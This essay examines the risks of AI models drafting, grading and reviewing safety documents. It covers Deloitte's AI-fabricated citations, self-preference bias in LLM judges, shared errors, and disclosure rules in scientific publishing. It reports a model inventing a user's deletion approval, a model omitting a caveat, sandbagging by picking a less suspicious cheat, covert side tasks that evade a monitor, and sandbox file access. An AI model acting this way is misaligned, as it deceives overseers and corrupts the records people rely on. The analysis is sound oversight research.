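Deloitte's mistakes were more extensive. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. In July 2025 the department published the report, which cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that some of its sources did not exist.

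Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte later removed a dozen references to two non-existent books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, two references to a non-existent report attributed to a Swedish professor, and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The quotation was credited to paragraphs that do not exist and to a judge whose name Deloitte had misspelled. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, which made the references look plausible even to someone who knew the field.

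In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) confirmed that AI tools had produced inaccurate citations in its report. The employment department had agreed to let a model help analyse the system's code. Separately, just before issuing the report, Deloitte staff used AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten an existing summary of the court case. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

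A missing title or page number in a citation shows that someone still needs to find the source. A model asked to complete the citation can fill the blank with something plausible, which hides the problem. Shortening the case summary carried a similar risk, because the model didn't have the judgment itself to check quotations against. Deloitte didn't say exactly how the invented quotation got in.

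The employment department learned about this only later. In correspondence released as Rishniw (2025), *Urgent response requested*, a senior official there complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without ever telling the department that AI had caused them. Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11 because the report was faulty and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's chief executive acknowledged that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

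Deloitte's eventual disclosure left the source of the errors unclear. The revised report, which the department published in October, names the model that helped to analyse the code in its methodology section. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that this was a "confession" and that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis. But Deloitte had traced the faulty citations to the formatting work. When the firm listed the report's changes in a letter to Rishniw, it mentioned the addition about code analysis but no disclosure about the formatting. Readers therefore learned about a use of AI that the client had approved, and could easily blame it for errors that arose elsewhere.

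Rudge's wider complaint is still partly justified, because Deloitte did not disclose in the original report that a model had helped with the analysis. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. Readers had to trust the firm on this, even though it had published an earlier version with invented sources.

### Corrections without a stated cause

AI developers also correct their safety documents, but they rarely explain in their lists of changes how an error arose. On 25 June, sixteen days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected its executive summary, which had called alignment risk "low" where the detailed section called it "very low". The mistake made the model sound more dangerous than Anthropic believed it was, so it was hardly self-serving. The difference between the two ratings was not trivial, since two months later senior staff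 disagreed over whether to raise the company's rating from "very low" to "low".

A model condensing the detailed section could have dropped the word "very". A person could have done the same, or worked from an old draft. The same round of corrections included a test in which models turn engineering drawings into computer designs. Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. A model that read the team's plans could have reported them as completed work, and so could a colleague who didn't know about a delay.

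The Mythos Preview card credited a quotation to the wrong Claude model. Unlike the invented quotation in Deloitte's report, the words were real, and a person copying from a folder of transcripts could have made the same mistake. On the day Anthropic corrected the attribution, it also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed Mythos Preview's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. Someone may have used an earlier version. There is no evidence either way on whether a model caused any of these errors.

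Deloitte's public correction was equally uninformative. In a note at the front of its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the main report, the firm wrote that it had corrected citations "which contained errors" and did not mention a cause. Tadros and Karp quote an unnamed source who said Deloitte's internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about AI, although the firm had already blamed its AI tools in the September letter. The public can read that letter because the government released it under a freedom of information law. Anthropic gave its explanation in the Concord case because a court ordered it to.

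Knowing what caused an error helps readers decide where else to look. If a person mistyped one word in the Fable 5 summary, the error is probably isolated, but if a model wrote the summary from the chapters, a careful reader should check its other claims against them too. Deloitte had to make this kind of wider search after a journalist asked about four sources in its report, and it found more errors when it checked the rest. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, a further corrected version replaced the report in February 2026.

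## When the assessed model helps to assess itself

The errors described so far were mostly slips, which can make a model look worse as easily as better. When the assessed model or a closely related one does part of the work, the errors may lean in one direction. The model may grade itself or related models too generously, miss the same problems as the work it checks, or describe its developer too favorably. A badly misaligned model might also mislead people on purpose. Readers may also check the model's work less carefully because it is well written. There is good evidence for some of these problems and little for others.

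### Self-preference

Self-preference matters most in grading, where the model's ratings become the published result. It can also affect analysis and review, because both may require the model to judge text that it or a related model wrote.

Researchers noticed the bias soon after they began using language models as judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traces an early name for it, "self-enhancement bias", to Zheng and colleagues in 2023. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues studied it in models that rated summaries and linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

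The early tests did not distinguish bias from good judgment. A strong model should prefer its own summaries to a weak model's because they are likely to be better, so counting its preferences is not enough to show bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this objection and adds that some later work controlled for quality but still did not separate harmful self-preference from the legitimate kind.

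Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got around the problem by choosing tasks that a program can mark. Twelve models followed instructions such as "no commas" and wrote code that had to pass a set of tests. The same models then judged whether each answer met each requirement. Since the researchers already knew the right verdict, they could count false passes, where an answer had failed but the judge passed it. They then calculated a ratio for each judge:

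self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own failures ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It presumably passed so little of the other models' broken code that passing a modest amount of its own produced a huge ratio. On the instruction-following tasks, nearly all the judges had ratios slightly above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no bias. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the task.

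Pombal and colleagues also looked at HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that judges mark against criteria written by people. Because no program could check the verdicts, they compared each judge with a panel of models. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points, and the bias shifted some models' scores by as much as 10. Criteria that describe faults, which lose an answer marks, were more vulnerable to this bias than criteria that describe merits. This is a problem for safety testing, where many of the criteria describe faults, such as deceiving the user or exceeding permissions.

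Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. Quality can't explain a gap between the two ranks, because the answer is the same. Every judge ranked itself higher than the outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

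The likely reason is that a judge doesn't need to recognise its own work to favour it. A model that treats a certain style as good will write in that style and reward it when grading. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests this explanation, but its 72 experiments also show that names have an effect. In word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, it favoured that identity instead.

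More capable models may not be fairer judges. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

How far the bias extends to related models is less certain, which matters because Anthropic usually has one Claude model grade another. Pombal and colleagues also found it within model families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, reports some favouritism in nine of the twelve pairings between different Qwen models. But when Garg had models rate short stories for *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), they favoured their own family only slightly.

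### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic tests its models for this bias because it relies on them as graders. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had a small Claude model produce transcripts of artificial tasks. In some of them, the small model did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The model under test then scored how safely the small model had behaved. Anthropic told it that the transcript came from either Claude or another leading model, and measured how much more leniently it scored transcripts labeled as Claude's.

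For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic ran a similar test in which every transcript contained unacceptable behaviour, so the results in the two cards are only roughly comparable.

| Model doing the grading | Extra leniency towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the prompt reminded the model that it was Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
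| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A clear bias |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | A clear bias of 0.1 points |

A tenth of a point out of ten is small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure. But the test measures only the effect of a label, because Anthropic used transcripts from a weaker model so that the graders would not be judging their own work. That design leaves out any preference for familiar text, which is a much larger part of the problem if *The Judge Is Not Impartial* is a fair guide. A grader could show no bias on Anthropic's test and still be lenient towards transcripts that resemble its own.

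Even a small average bias in a grader can also matter when a cut-off score decides which transcripts people read. To look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 1,000 of Mythos Preview's test transcripts from 0 to 10. A researcher followed up only those that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for being otherwise concerning. If a grader took one point off every tenth transcript, its bias would average only 0.1 points, but a transcript that deserved a 2 for sandbagging could drop to 1, and no person would look at it.

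### Errors that author and checker share

Even a perfectly impartial checker can fail if its errors are correlated with those of the model it checks. If a model misreads a specification when it writes code, it will quite possibly misread it again when it checks the code. This problem affects every role in which a model checks something, including reviewing, grading and building tests. A model that overlooks a way of failing is unlikely to write a test for it, and the missing test then looks like a clean result.

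I know of no way to separate this from favouritism in the coding results.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 could be high because the model favoured its own code or because it repeated its original misunderstanding. The faulty work passes either way, so the difference hardly matters to someone reading a safety document, but it matters to the developer because training a grader to be less partial would not correct a misunderstanding it shares with the model that wrote the code.

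Using judges from several companies helps with both problems. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of five models from different families, the bias fell, and accuracy rose or stayed the same. Some bias remained, and the improvement came mainly from including good judges and less from mixing families. The researchers note that most models are probably related to some degree, because they learn from similar data or from each other's outputs, and that nobody has settled how to measure this.

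A developer also has a reason to prefer a closely related model as the checker. Garg cites research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even others with the same training data. The best monitor for a model may therefore be one built on the same base, but Garg warns that such a monitor may inherit the model's dispositions and blind spots. Anthropic faces this trade-off whenever it chooses a reviewer, because another Claude model may be better at choosing where to look for problems but may also miss them.

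### The developer's framing

Developers train their models to behave in ways they approve of, and a model may also pick up some of how its developer sees itself. This affects drafting and editing most, where a choice between two accurate words can change how serious a finding sounds. It also affects reviewing, because a reviewer with the same inclination won't notice that the wording favors the developer. Policy submissions are particularly susceptible because they are mostly argument.

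*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models play down their makers' controversies. The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, had 21 of the companies' models discuss them using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourable each response was. They registered their plan before running the experiment, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The researchers found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

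In one of Finke and Casper's examples, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended no significant change to the customer's relationship with the company. They chose their examples from the most extreme responses, and the average effect was smaller. It was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always favoured its own company and always condemned the others. They point out that no usable model could come close to 1, so 0.15 is larger than it looks.

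The experiment used news stories rather than test results, and nobody appears to have repeated it with system cards. But an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 4a*, describes something similar in Anthropic's own tests. It reports that self-serving bias was lower than ever, and that the remaining bias was a reluctance to disparage Anthropic rather than loyalty to the particular model. If so, having a different Claude model do the review would not remove it.

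However, Mythos Preview objected to mild wording when it reviewed the Opus 4.7 card, so any inclination to favour Anthropic did not stop it from criticising the company. Human staff also have reasons to describe their employer kindly. A model that shares their view adds to a bias the document would probably have anyway, and the developer loses a reader who might have corrected it.

### Deliberate distortion

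A misaligned model might distort an assessment on purpose. Anthropic raised this risk when Opus 4.6 worked on its own tests. Any role in the assessment would give the model some opportunity to do this, but building tests and analysing results would give it the most.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic acknowledges that a clever enough model could fool the company's assessments by hiding its intentions or abilities. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found no sandbagging, no openly malicious actions and no long-running deception.

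The monitoring did find rare cases of more ordinary dishonesty. In one, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it invented a quotation from the user giving that approval. Anthropic believes that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. That is reassuring about its motives, but the invented approval is still a false record that anyone who later audited the work would have relied on.

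Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, mostly on an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, the model appeared to treat a caveat as important and then left it out of its answer. Anthropic does not regard this as a sign of significant misalignment. Leaving out such caveats would be a serious fault in a model that drafts safety documents, whatever the cause. Here too, a Claude-based system examined the transcripts, and Claude sorted the findings into groups, which people then reviewed.

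Anthropic has tested whether a model could hide its conduct if it tried. In one test, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Under realistic conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time, more often than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the models most capable of such covert work that it has tested, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

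So the case against deliberate distortion is that searches have found no sign of it and that models are fairly bad at concealment. The second reason gets weaker as models improve, and this also weakens the first, because finding no sign of distortion means less when the model could have hidden it.

### People who check less

The last problem is that people tend to defer to automated output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Fluent prose probably encourages this, because it gives reviewers less reason to stop and ask what a paragraph means than clumsy prose does. The problem arises mainly when the model drafts or edits the documentation.

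Tech Times warns of "rubber-stamp oversight", in which a person formally approves a model's judgment without really examining it. The evidence that this happens with safety documents is circumstantial. The lawyers in the Concord case and the staff at Deloitte checked the model's output but missed errors.

In Anthropic's biology tests, teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the model's "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only a shallow connection to the question. A hurried reviewer who checked only that each paper existed would miss this problem.

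A model that sorts evidence also determines which evidence people see. In the sandbagging check on Mythos Preview, the researcher followed up 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts out of the 1,000. One showed genuine sandbagging-related behaviour, in which the model found several ways to cheat and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. Another was a false alarm, because Sonnet 4.6 had seen only part of a long transcript. As in the search of contractors' conversations, human reading corrected the grader where it was too suspicious but not where it was too lenient.

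### What the critics argue

Critics of Anthropic's assessments complain that too much depends on judgment that outsiders can't examine. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes that decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are "a function of vibes": staff gather a lot of data and decide how they feel about it. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

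A model's assessment of itself can more easily influence a decision when the standard is loose. If the decision depends on a threshold score fixed in advance, a slightly generous grader changes the outcome only when the result is close. But when staff weigh all the evidence together, a few generous grades and mild summaries can affect the decision without anyone being able to say where.

cheema's complaint, that Anthropic says little about how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, points to a different difficulty. A grader could mark every transcript correctly and the assessment would still mislead readers if the model had been on its best behaviour.

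Critics can also point to the circularity that Anthropic acknowledged when Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own tests.

### How good the replies are

Defenders of the practice can reply that a different model reviews the work, as Mythos 5 emphasized at the end of its review of the Fable 5.1 card. There is some advantage in using a model with no direct stake in the verdict. But it may still share the assessed model's errors and view of the developer, and in the August risk report Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment.

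People also read samples of the evidence. For Fable 5.1, experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts the tests generated, chosen in various ways. Reading hundreds is enough to reveal a grader that is often wrong, but is unlikely to catch rare behaviour. Someone who reads 500 transcripts at random has only about a 5% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

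Outside testing is the strongest reply, since outsiders can use their own tests and graders. Anthropic admits in the Fable 5.1 card that external evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including the one in which a model read files outside its sandbox. This supports outside testing and makes internal testing look rather unreliable.

However, outsiders often depend on the developer. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. If a model's grading had inflated some of Anthropic's scores, the error would have carried over into METR's assessment. In November, METR (2026) explained that it had drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card,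 that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. METR refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

Finally, the published reviews did report faults. Mythos 5 criticised omissions, redactions and an overly reassuring section, so it did not simply approve whatever it was given. But the faults a reviewer reports do not show how many it missed, and how far readers can trust its approval depends largely on that number.

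### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one draft in ten has a material flaw, one that would change a reader's view of the risk. Two reviewers each pass 95% of sound drafts. The independent reviewer passes 40% of flawed drafts, while the other, which shares many of the author's errors, passes 80%.

Out of 1,000 drafts, 900 are sound and 100 are flawed:

| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer with correlated errors |
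|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts passed | 900 × 0.95 = 855 | 900 × 0.95 = 855 |
| Flawed drafts passed | 100 × 0.40 = 40 | 100 × 0.80 = 80 |
| All drafts passed | 895 | 935 |
| Chance that a passed draft is flawed | 40 ÷ 895 ≈ 4.5% | 80 ÷ 935 ≈ 8.6% |

The chance of a flaw is 10% before any review. Approval from the independent reviewer cuts it by more than half, while approval from the other reviewer barely changes it.

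A second opinion helps only if it is independent too. If another reviewer also passes 40% of flawed drafts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, then 16 flawed drafts and about 812 sound ones pass both reviews, and the chance that a passed draft is flawed falls to 1.9%. If the second reviewer is a copy that always reaches the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 4.5% however many copies the developer runs.

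From the outside, the two reviewers look almost the same. If a developer publishes ten documents a year, either reviewer would pass about nine. Their written reviews might be equally thoughtful, and both would sometimes find real faults. Real reviews are also less clear-cut than a pass or a fail. For example, Mythos 5 approved the Fable 5.1 draft and listed reservations in the same paragraph.

To tell the two apart, a reader must know how often the reviewer misses flaws in such drafts. A developer could measure this by planting known errors in old drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches. This would also answer Buck Shlegeris's question about what the reviewer does when staff make a summary unreasonable. The planted errors should include some that the authoring model tends to make, because a reviewer may easily catch crude errors and still miss those it tends to make too. Without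 this measurement, a reader can at least ask which models wrote and reviewed the draft, and whether the reviewer saw the underlying evidence or only the finished text.

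## What scientific publishing requires and how well it works

Readers can find out which model wrote a safety document, and which one checked it, only if the developer volunteers that information. Scientific authors have less choice, because many journals and conferences have required them to disclose AI use since 2023. Medical editors were demanding the names of human ghostwriters long before that. AI developers could adopt these rules, and enough authors have now worked under them to show where they fail.

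### Why a model cannot be an author

Publishers agree that an AI tool cannot be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) states in *Use of AI by Authors* that AI tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals on misconduct, adds that a model is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. In an older survey, *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Springer, whose parent company publishes *Nature*, also says that authorship carries accountability, which nobody can effectively apply to a language model.

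The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main scholarly society in computing, requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the work. ACM (2023) also refuses collective authorship, so a group cannot sign in place of its members. ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, requires a human author "for accountability" in its 2026 rules, even for research produced entirely by a model.

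These rules don't depend on how well the model works. A model that found a proof no person had managed would still be ineligible for authorship. The people who sign the paper also answer for the model's mistakes. For example, *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from ACM's computing education conference SIGCSE TS, treats invented references as grounds for rejecting a paper before review.

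### From bans to disclosure

Some of the first rules on AI-generated text were bans. The Decoder reported that ICML, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, prohibited text from large language models in papers for its 2023 meeting unless the text was part of an experiment. The journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023.

Neither ban lasted. *Science* began to allow AI help with disclosure that November, and ICML now permits it too. Before *Science* changed its policy, COPE had told authors to describe any AI use in their methods section, and ACM had asked for full disclosure of generated content, exempting only translation and tools for spelling and grammar. ICMJE (2024) added guidance on how to acknowledge AI assistance.

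In 2026 the rules began to diverge. ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in January, and its guidance now allows editors to treat non-disclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. By June, ACM no longer required authors to disclose AI help with writing, but it did ask for a detailed account of any AI use in the research itself. ICLR has replaced its blanket rule with a list of tasks in its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*. NeurIPS (2026) asks for very little in its main-track handbook, but it requires that people write the text of position papers, which argue for a view and may contain no experiments.

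| Body and date | Uses that authors must disclose | Where | Is copy-editing exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, 2026 | Any use in producing the work, with the tool and its purpose | Cover letter and the relevant part of the paper | No exemption stated |
| COPE, 2023 | Writing, images, data collection and analysis | Methods or a similar section | No exemption stated |
| Springer, older text | Any use of a language model | Methods | *Nature*'s policy has since exempted it |
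| *Science*, November 2023 | Use in the research or the writing | Cover letter and acknowledgements, with prompts in the methods | No exemption stated |
| ACM, 2026 | Any use in the research itself | Methods | Yes, along with all other help with writing |
| ICLR, for 2027 | Listed research tasks, and translation | A mandatory section and the submission form | Disclosure recommended |
| NeurIPS main track, 2026 | Important, original or non-standard parts of the method | Description of the experiments | Yes, along with basic coding help |
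| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | How authors used AI tools in preparing the paper | A statement at submission | Permitted, but authors must state it |
| ICML, 2026 | None, though it encourages authors to explain notable uses in their research | Not specified | Yes, in effect |

Disclosure policies differ mostly on prose. ACM no longer asks authors to disclose whether a model drafted the introduction, while ICMJE asks them to name the tool. Policies on research agree more, although NeurIPS and ICML leave much to the author's judgment of what is important or notable. It is also hard to sort tasks by name into those that need disclosure and those that don't. ACM exempted translation in 2023, along with spell-checking, but ICLR now lists it with interpreting results among the uses that authors must disclose.

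### What authors write

The best evidence on compliance comes from computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, August 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy. Most of these policies closely followed that of one of four scholarly societies, none of which specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

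The researchers then collected 13,867 statements from two conferences. At ICLR 2026, 64% of 19,525 submissions included one. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, 40% of 3,216 accepted papers did. ICLR had told authors to disclose any use of a model, so the remaining 36% either did not use one or broke the rule, and readers can't tell which from a missing statement. For 2027, ICLR has made the section mandatory and supplied a template in which authors also list the important tasks for which they did not use a model.

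Editing is the most common use, mentioned in 96.5% of statements from ICLR and 81.4% of those from EMNLP. Coding is second, at 16.1% and 23.3%. Only about 2% of statements from each conference mention generating synthetic data.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02. Editing for readability, the use authors disclose most often, scored below 2.5. This doesn't prove that authors conceal other uses, since far more people use a model to fix their English than to generate a dataset. Ratings rose by about half a point on average, whatever the task, if the model did most of the work and the author checked it loosely.

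A typical statement is one or two sentences long. About half of the ICLR statements include what the author did not use a model for, which respondents considered the least necessary detail. Although 71% of respondents expected a declaration of responsibility, only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements contained one.

The same three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It is one of the more complete statements: in it, the researchers describe the editing, accept responsibility and say that the model "was not involved in the ideation, research methodology, or experimental design". Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that the same people had written the papers, but the papers had no authors in common, and an AI detector flagged the statement as machine-written. The statement may be true of all 95 papers, but readers can't have learned much from it about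 any one of them. A disclosure template risks being just as uninformative.

The survey's respondents chose to take part, so they may care more about disclosure than most researchers do. The counts also depend on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found and classified the statements. On samples that people had also labelled, the model scored 100% for finding statements, 96.5% for the details in them and 90.6% for the tasks.

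In their disclosure statement, Mohapatra and Pruthi say that Claude Code helped them write software for the project, but they don't mention Gemini. They aren't hiding Gemini's role, since they describe its work and accuracy when they explain their method. But someone who read only the statement would learn about the minor use of AI and miss the one the results depend on. A system card could mislead readers in the same way if it had a paragraph on AI assistance but mentioned its AI graders only in a chapter 200 pages later.

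### Comparing declarations with the text

Medical authors disclose far less. Authors declared AI use in about 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network's journals and 5.7% of those submitted to BMJ's journals, according to a summary of two research letters reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). In the JAMA group, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language. The summary describes the totals as likely underreported. The gap between 3% and 64% is hard to explain by differences in use alone, even though computer scientists probably use these tools more than doctors do.

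Measuring concealment requires estimating actual AI use from the text and comparing it with what authors declared. The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track came close to doing this in 2026. They required authors to say how they had used AI and to attest that they had used it only for copy-editing or similarly peripheral changes to the main text. They then ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text, and reports the share flagged. It flagged every window in 28.2% of the papers.

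NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, without review and asked for evidence of compliance on another 123. It rejected 22 of the 178 at a lower threshold, half the windows, because their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. The organisers don't report how many of the other 156 had honest declarations, so the rate of false ones is unknown. They concluded that relying on authors' word was "insufficient".

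The estimates are less reliable than they look. When the organisers used shorter windows of about 100 words, the share of papers with every window flagged dropped from 28.2% to 2.16%. The smaller figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because none of ten papers written by ChatGPT had every window flagged at that length. The organisers chose high thresholds and the shorter windows, accepting that they would miss some AI text in order to wrongly accuse fewer people.

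They also checked 159 papers from a 2022 conference, published before ChatGPT existed, and none had half its windows flagged. In tests on ten passages, Pangram flagged text that a model had written from a one-sentence plan, but not proofreading, light copy-editing, or passages in which a model had written the last fifth. A detector like this can catch an author who had a model write the whole paper, but not one who had it write a few crucial sentences.

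*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of texts by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but gives no separate figure for non-native speakers. Its results are also weak evidence about papers in general. With the standard windows, 42.7% of position papers scored at least 90%, compared with 9.3% in a sample from the conference's track on datasets and evaluations.

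People also break explicit promises. ICML let some of its 2026 reviewers use language models and forbade others to. According to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), ICML found that 398 reviewers had broken the rules they had agreed to, and it rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. These rules applied to reviewing papers rather than writing them.

Dishonesty only partly explains why researchers don't disclose AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which common reasons for not disclosing were that the author had judged the use appropriate or thought it normal. This should worry an AI developer more than a university, because Anthropic's engineers work with Claude all day, and someone who asks it to tidy a results table may think that no more worth reporting than using a spreadsheet. A developer that relies on staff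 to volunteer what they consider notable, as ICML relies on authors, will probably miss the most routine uses, including grading.

### Ghostwritten medical papers

Medical journals had a problem with hidden writers well before language models. Drug companies paid professionals to draft papers about their products, then recruited academics to sign them. Documents released in litigation showed that Wyeth, which sold hormone therapy for menopause, did this through a firm called DesignWrite. The papers were competently written, but readers thought an independent doctor had decided what to emphasize, when the company selling the drug had.

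Editors responded by separating credit from disclosure. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, someone who only helps with writing, editing or proofreading does not qualify as an author, but the authors should acknowledge that person. The Texas Heart Institute Journal also asks for each writer's degrees, affiliation and type of assistance, and whether anyone paid them. According to BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship*, BMJ publishes a statement of who did what in planning, conducting and reporting the work.

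Journals still disagree about whether the person who writes the first draft must be listed as an author. Some require it, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, because a first draft is "the intellectual framework for all future revisions". Others accept an acknowledgement that states who paid. The first group's reasoning is sound and also applies to AI models. A draft sets the order of the material and how much space each point gets, and later editors mostly revise the sentences already there. An editor could improve every sentence of a machine-written model card, like those in Toma and colleagues' experiment, without noticing that the caveats were missing.

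Ghostwriters also often know little about the underlying work. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* objects that a ghost author can make a text readable but cannot verify it. The academic who signs the text may be unable to verify it too. ICMJE addressed this in January 2026 in its annotated recommendations, under which all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and research agreements with a sponsor should guarantee that access.

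### Which rules suit a system card

The comparison with ghostwriting fails in one important respect: the company behind a ghostwritten paper hid behind an academic author, whereas a system card has the company's name on the cover. Readers already know that Anthropic or OpenAI wants its model to look safe, but not whether a model graded the tests, so they don't know what kinds of error to look for.

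Models also have an advantage over ghostwriters because someone can rerun them. An outsider with the transcripts and the right version of Claude Opus 4.8 could repeat its ratings of Mythos 5.1's training and count the disagreements. The rules for using a model as a research instrument are therefore more useful here than the rules for writers. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the model's role, exact version, settings and prompts, and to validate its output against human judgment. They describe an experiment in which a model judging the quality of software requirements agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. A model that grades easy transcripts well could likewise fail on hard ones.

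Researchers need more than a model's name to rerun it, though. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

Publishing rules also depend on a named author and an editor who can reject a paper or retract it years later. System cards often have neither. ACM would not accept a paper signed simply "Anthropic", and that company's pilot risk report is unusual in naming four authors. Nobody can reject a system card, and the model usually goes on sale whatever an outside reader thinks of the document. METR's assessments are the nearest thing to peer review, but METR can't hold up publication until the developer answers its questions, so a vague sentence that a journal's reviewer would have questioned stays vague.

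Rules on conflicts of interest are poorly suited to AI authorship. NeurIPS asks authors to list outside funding and financial relationships from the previous 36 months, but they needn't repeat the employer given as their main affiliation, so an Anthropic employee writing about Claude would have little to add. The form also has no place to report a conflict of interest arising from the AI tool. COPE says a model can't be an author partly because it can't declare its interests, but this doesn't settle what the human authors should declare when the assessed model has marked its own tests. The rule for medical writers is a better guide. A developer adapting it would give the model's version, who made it and how it is related to the assessed model, instead of the writer's affiliation and who paid them.

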